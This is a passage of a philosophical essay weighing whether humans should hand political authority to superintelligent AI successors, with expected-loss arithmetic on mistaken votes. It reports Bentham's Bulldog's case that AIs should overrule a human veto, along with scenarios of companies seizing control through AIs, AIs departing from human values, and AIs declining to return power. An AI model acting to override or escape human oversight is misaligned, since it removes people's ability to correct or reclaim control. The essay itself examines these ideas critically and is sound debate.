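His main argument is that these systems would be wiser, kinder and faster than people. He considers letting humans keep a veto, but compares this to letting a chess novice overrule Magnus Carlsen. He also expects people to reject some of the best advice, such as advice about wild animal suffering. If a majority voted against a handover that such systems recommended, he would presumably see the vote as another human error. An epistemic democrat who thinks good judgment confers authority can't easily object, because he has only replaced her voters with better judges.

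The chess comparison assumes that everyone agrees on the goal. Carlsen and the novice both want checkmate, so the novice has no reason to interfere. But Faggella and Émile Torres disagree about what would count as winning. A patient may also refuse an operation from the best surgeon in the world, although the life she is risking is her own.

AI systems also couldn't settle the question of succession as neutral judges, because giving them the final say over whether machines should rule would already put machines in charge.

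Bentham's Bulldog has several replies to the charge that a handover would disenfranchise humans. He expects almost all future minds to be digital, so continued human rule might disenfranchise far more beings. He thinks voting may be valuable only for its results, and points out that people already hand power to representatives and don't let children vote. But voters can remove their representatives, and children can vote once they grow up. His most attractive suggestion is a compromise in which humans keep the solar system and AIs decide what to do with the rest of the universe. People might well accept that, but it would be closer to coexistence than to replacement.

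All this depends on finding out which systems judge well. In a sequel, *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog admits that nobody can check most philosophical answers. He describes a plan from the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would train many superintelligent systems to reason in different ways, some relying more on intuition and others more on simple theories. They would test the systems on mathematics, science and forecasting, then trust the winners' answers to questions nobody can check.

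The plan could eliminate systems that reason carelessly, but it might not identify the ones with the right values. Suppose two systems make the same forecasts, but one believes that a machine's happiness matters as much as a person's and the other believes it doesn't matter at all. They would get the same score on every test and still disagree about succession. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that good reasoning may not lead to the right moral view without the right starting intuitions.

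Developers could instead train a system on the moral judgments of a large crowd. Karge notes that Schuster and Kilov have examined whether this could produce moral expertise. But such a system would probably also learn the crowd's shared mistakes, which are where people would most need a better judge.

Another reader on Forethought's site feared that anyone who could rewrite the AIs would control every institution at once. Bentham's Bulldog answered that AIs under a corporation's influence presumably wouldn't be virtuous, so his proposal wouldn't apply to them. The reader replied that a company could make the AIs virtuous to encourage a handover, then seize control. This is a serious problem, because tests before the handover can't show who will be able to change the systems later.

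Another reader asked how an AI aligned with human values could discover that those values were wrong. It would share our mistakes if it stuck to them, but look exactly like a system that had gone wrong if it abandoned them. Bentham's Bulldog wants AIs to aim at whatever is truly best, so on his view a departure from human values might be a success. But the people deciding whether to switch the system off couldn't easily tell whether it was.

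### Authority without truth

Waldron and the philosopher Thomas Christiano both hold the procedural view that a fair vote can bind people even if its result is wrong. As Schwartzberg presents their views, people disagree about what is good, and majority rule respects them as judges by giving each person's vote equal weight. Giving an expert two votes would fail to show this respect, even if she were usually right. The political scientist Robert Dahl similarly argued that everyone's interests deserve equal consideration and that we should presume each adult to be the best judge of her own.

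Estlund objects that if fairness were all that mattered, people could flip a coin. Everyone would have the same chance of changing the outcome, which is zero, and a coin flip is much cheaper than an election. Schwartzberg replies that a coin is suitable when we want to keep reasons out of a decision. Political decisions should respond to people's reasons, so a fair procedure has to count their judgments. This is a good answer, and it doesn't require those judgments to be correct.

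Equal respect may be Helen's best reason to accept defeat in an ordinary vote, even though it gives her no evidence about the successors' worth. But it may not oblige her to accept the end of human rule. Dahl thought democracy can't survive without certain political rights. A majority that permanently abolished those rights would take away the equal standing that had given its members a claim to her obedience.

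Equal respect would also seem to require giving a vote to any machines that had interests of their own. Bentham's Bulldog suggests giving digital minds political rights, and expects they would eventually be numerous enough to make nearly all decisions. Humans could then lose power through an apparently fair procedure. But a company that ran a billion copies of one model might control a billion votes, and the copies would be so alike that their agreement would be little better evidence than one copy's opinion.

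### The cost of a mistaken yes

Someone who thinks a majority may decide still has to ask how reliable it needs to be. That depends on how bad each mistake would be. Suppose that a wrongful yes, which replaces humanity with something worse, is 99 times as bad as a wrongful no, which turns down something better. Let p be the probability that succession would be better, and count a wrongful no as a loss of 1. Then:

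- Choosing yes has an expected loss of 99 × (1 − p).
- Choosing no has an expected loss of p.

Yes is the better choice only if p > 99 × (1 − p), so p must be above 0.99. The majority that outvoted Helen, at 95%, doesn't meet this standard. If a vote for succession were right only 55% of the time, as it could be when many voters copy the same source, a yes would have an expected loss of 44.55 and a no 0.55. A majority against succession needs much less support, because people should refuse even if they think succession is 98% likely to be better.

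One response is to require a larger majority. Condorcet wanted more than a bare majority for criminal convictions, where a mistake would punish an innocent person. If voters are independent, have a competence of 0.51 and start with no reason to favour either answer, a lead of 115 votes raises the probability that the majority is right above 0.99. But if they share evidence that might be misleading, even a large lead may not be enough. In the earlier example of shared evidence, a 60–40 split made the majority only 78% likely to be right, however many people voted. Requiring 60% in that example would still allow the mistakes, and requiring two-thirds would block every proposal, good or bad.

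How much worse a wrongful yes would be than a wrongful no depends largely on whether people could undo it. Suppose the right choice would produce one more unit of value a year than the wrong one for a million years. A permanent wrongful yes would lose a million units. A wrongful no that voters corrected after 50 years would lose 50, so the wrongful yes would be 20,000 times as bad.

Refusal can become permanent too. Bentham's Bulldog notes that humans have kept harmful institutions for very long periods, and he doubts that leaving power with humans for now is obviously safer than giving it to AIs that might hand it back. If there were a 1% chance of permanently losing the opportunity during those 50 years, a wrongful no would have an expected loss of about 10,050 units, and a wrongful yes would be about 99 times as bad. With a 10% chance, it would be only about 10 times as bad, and a yes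 would need about a 0.91 probability of being right. He suggests a legal process for humans to take power back, which would make a wrongful yes less harmful. But that process would work only if very powerful AIs complied, whereas humans who hold power can give it up whenever they choose.

Being able to vote again also creates a risk. Successionists can ask for another vote each time they lose, but their opponents may never get one after successors are approved. Suppose that successors would be worse, and that each vote has an independent 5% chance of approving them anyway. Over twenty votes, the chance of approving them at least once would be 64%.
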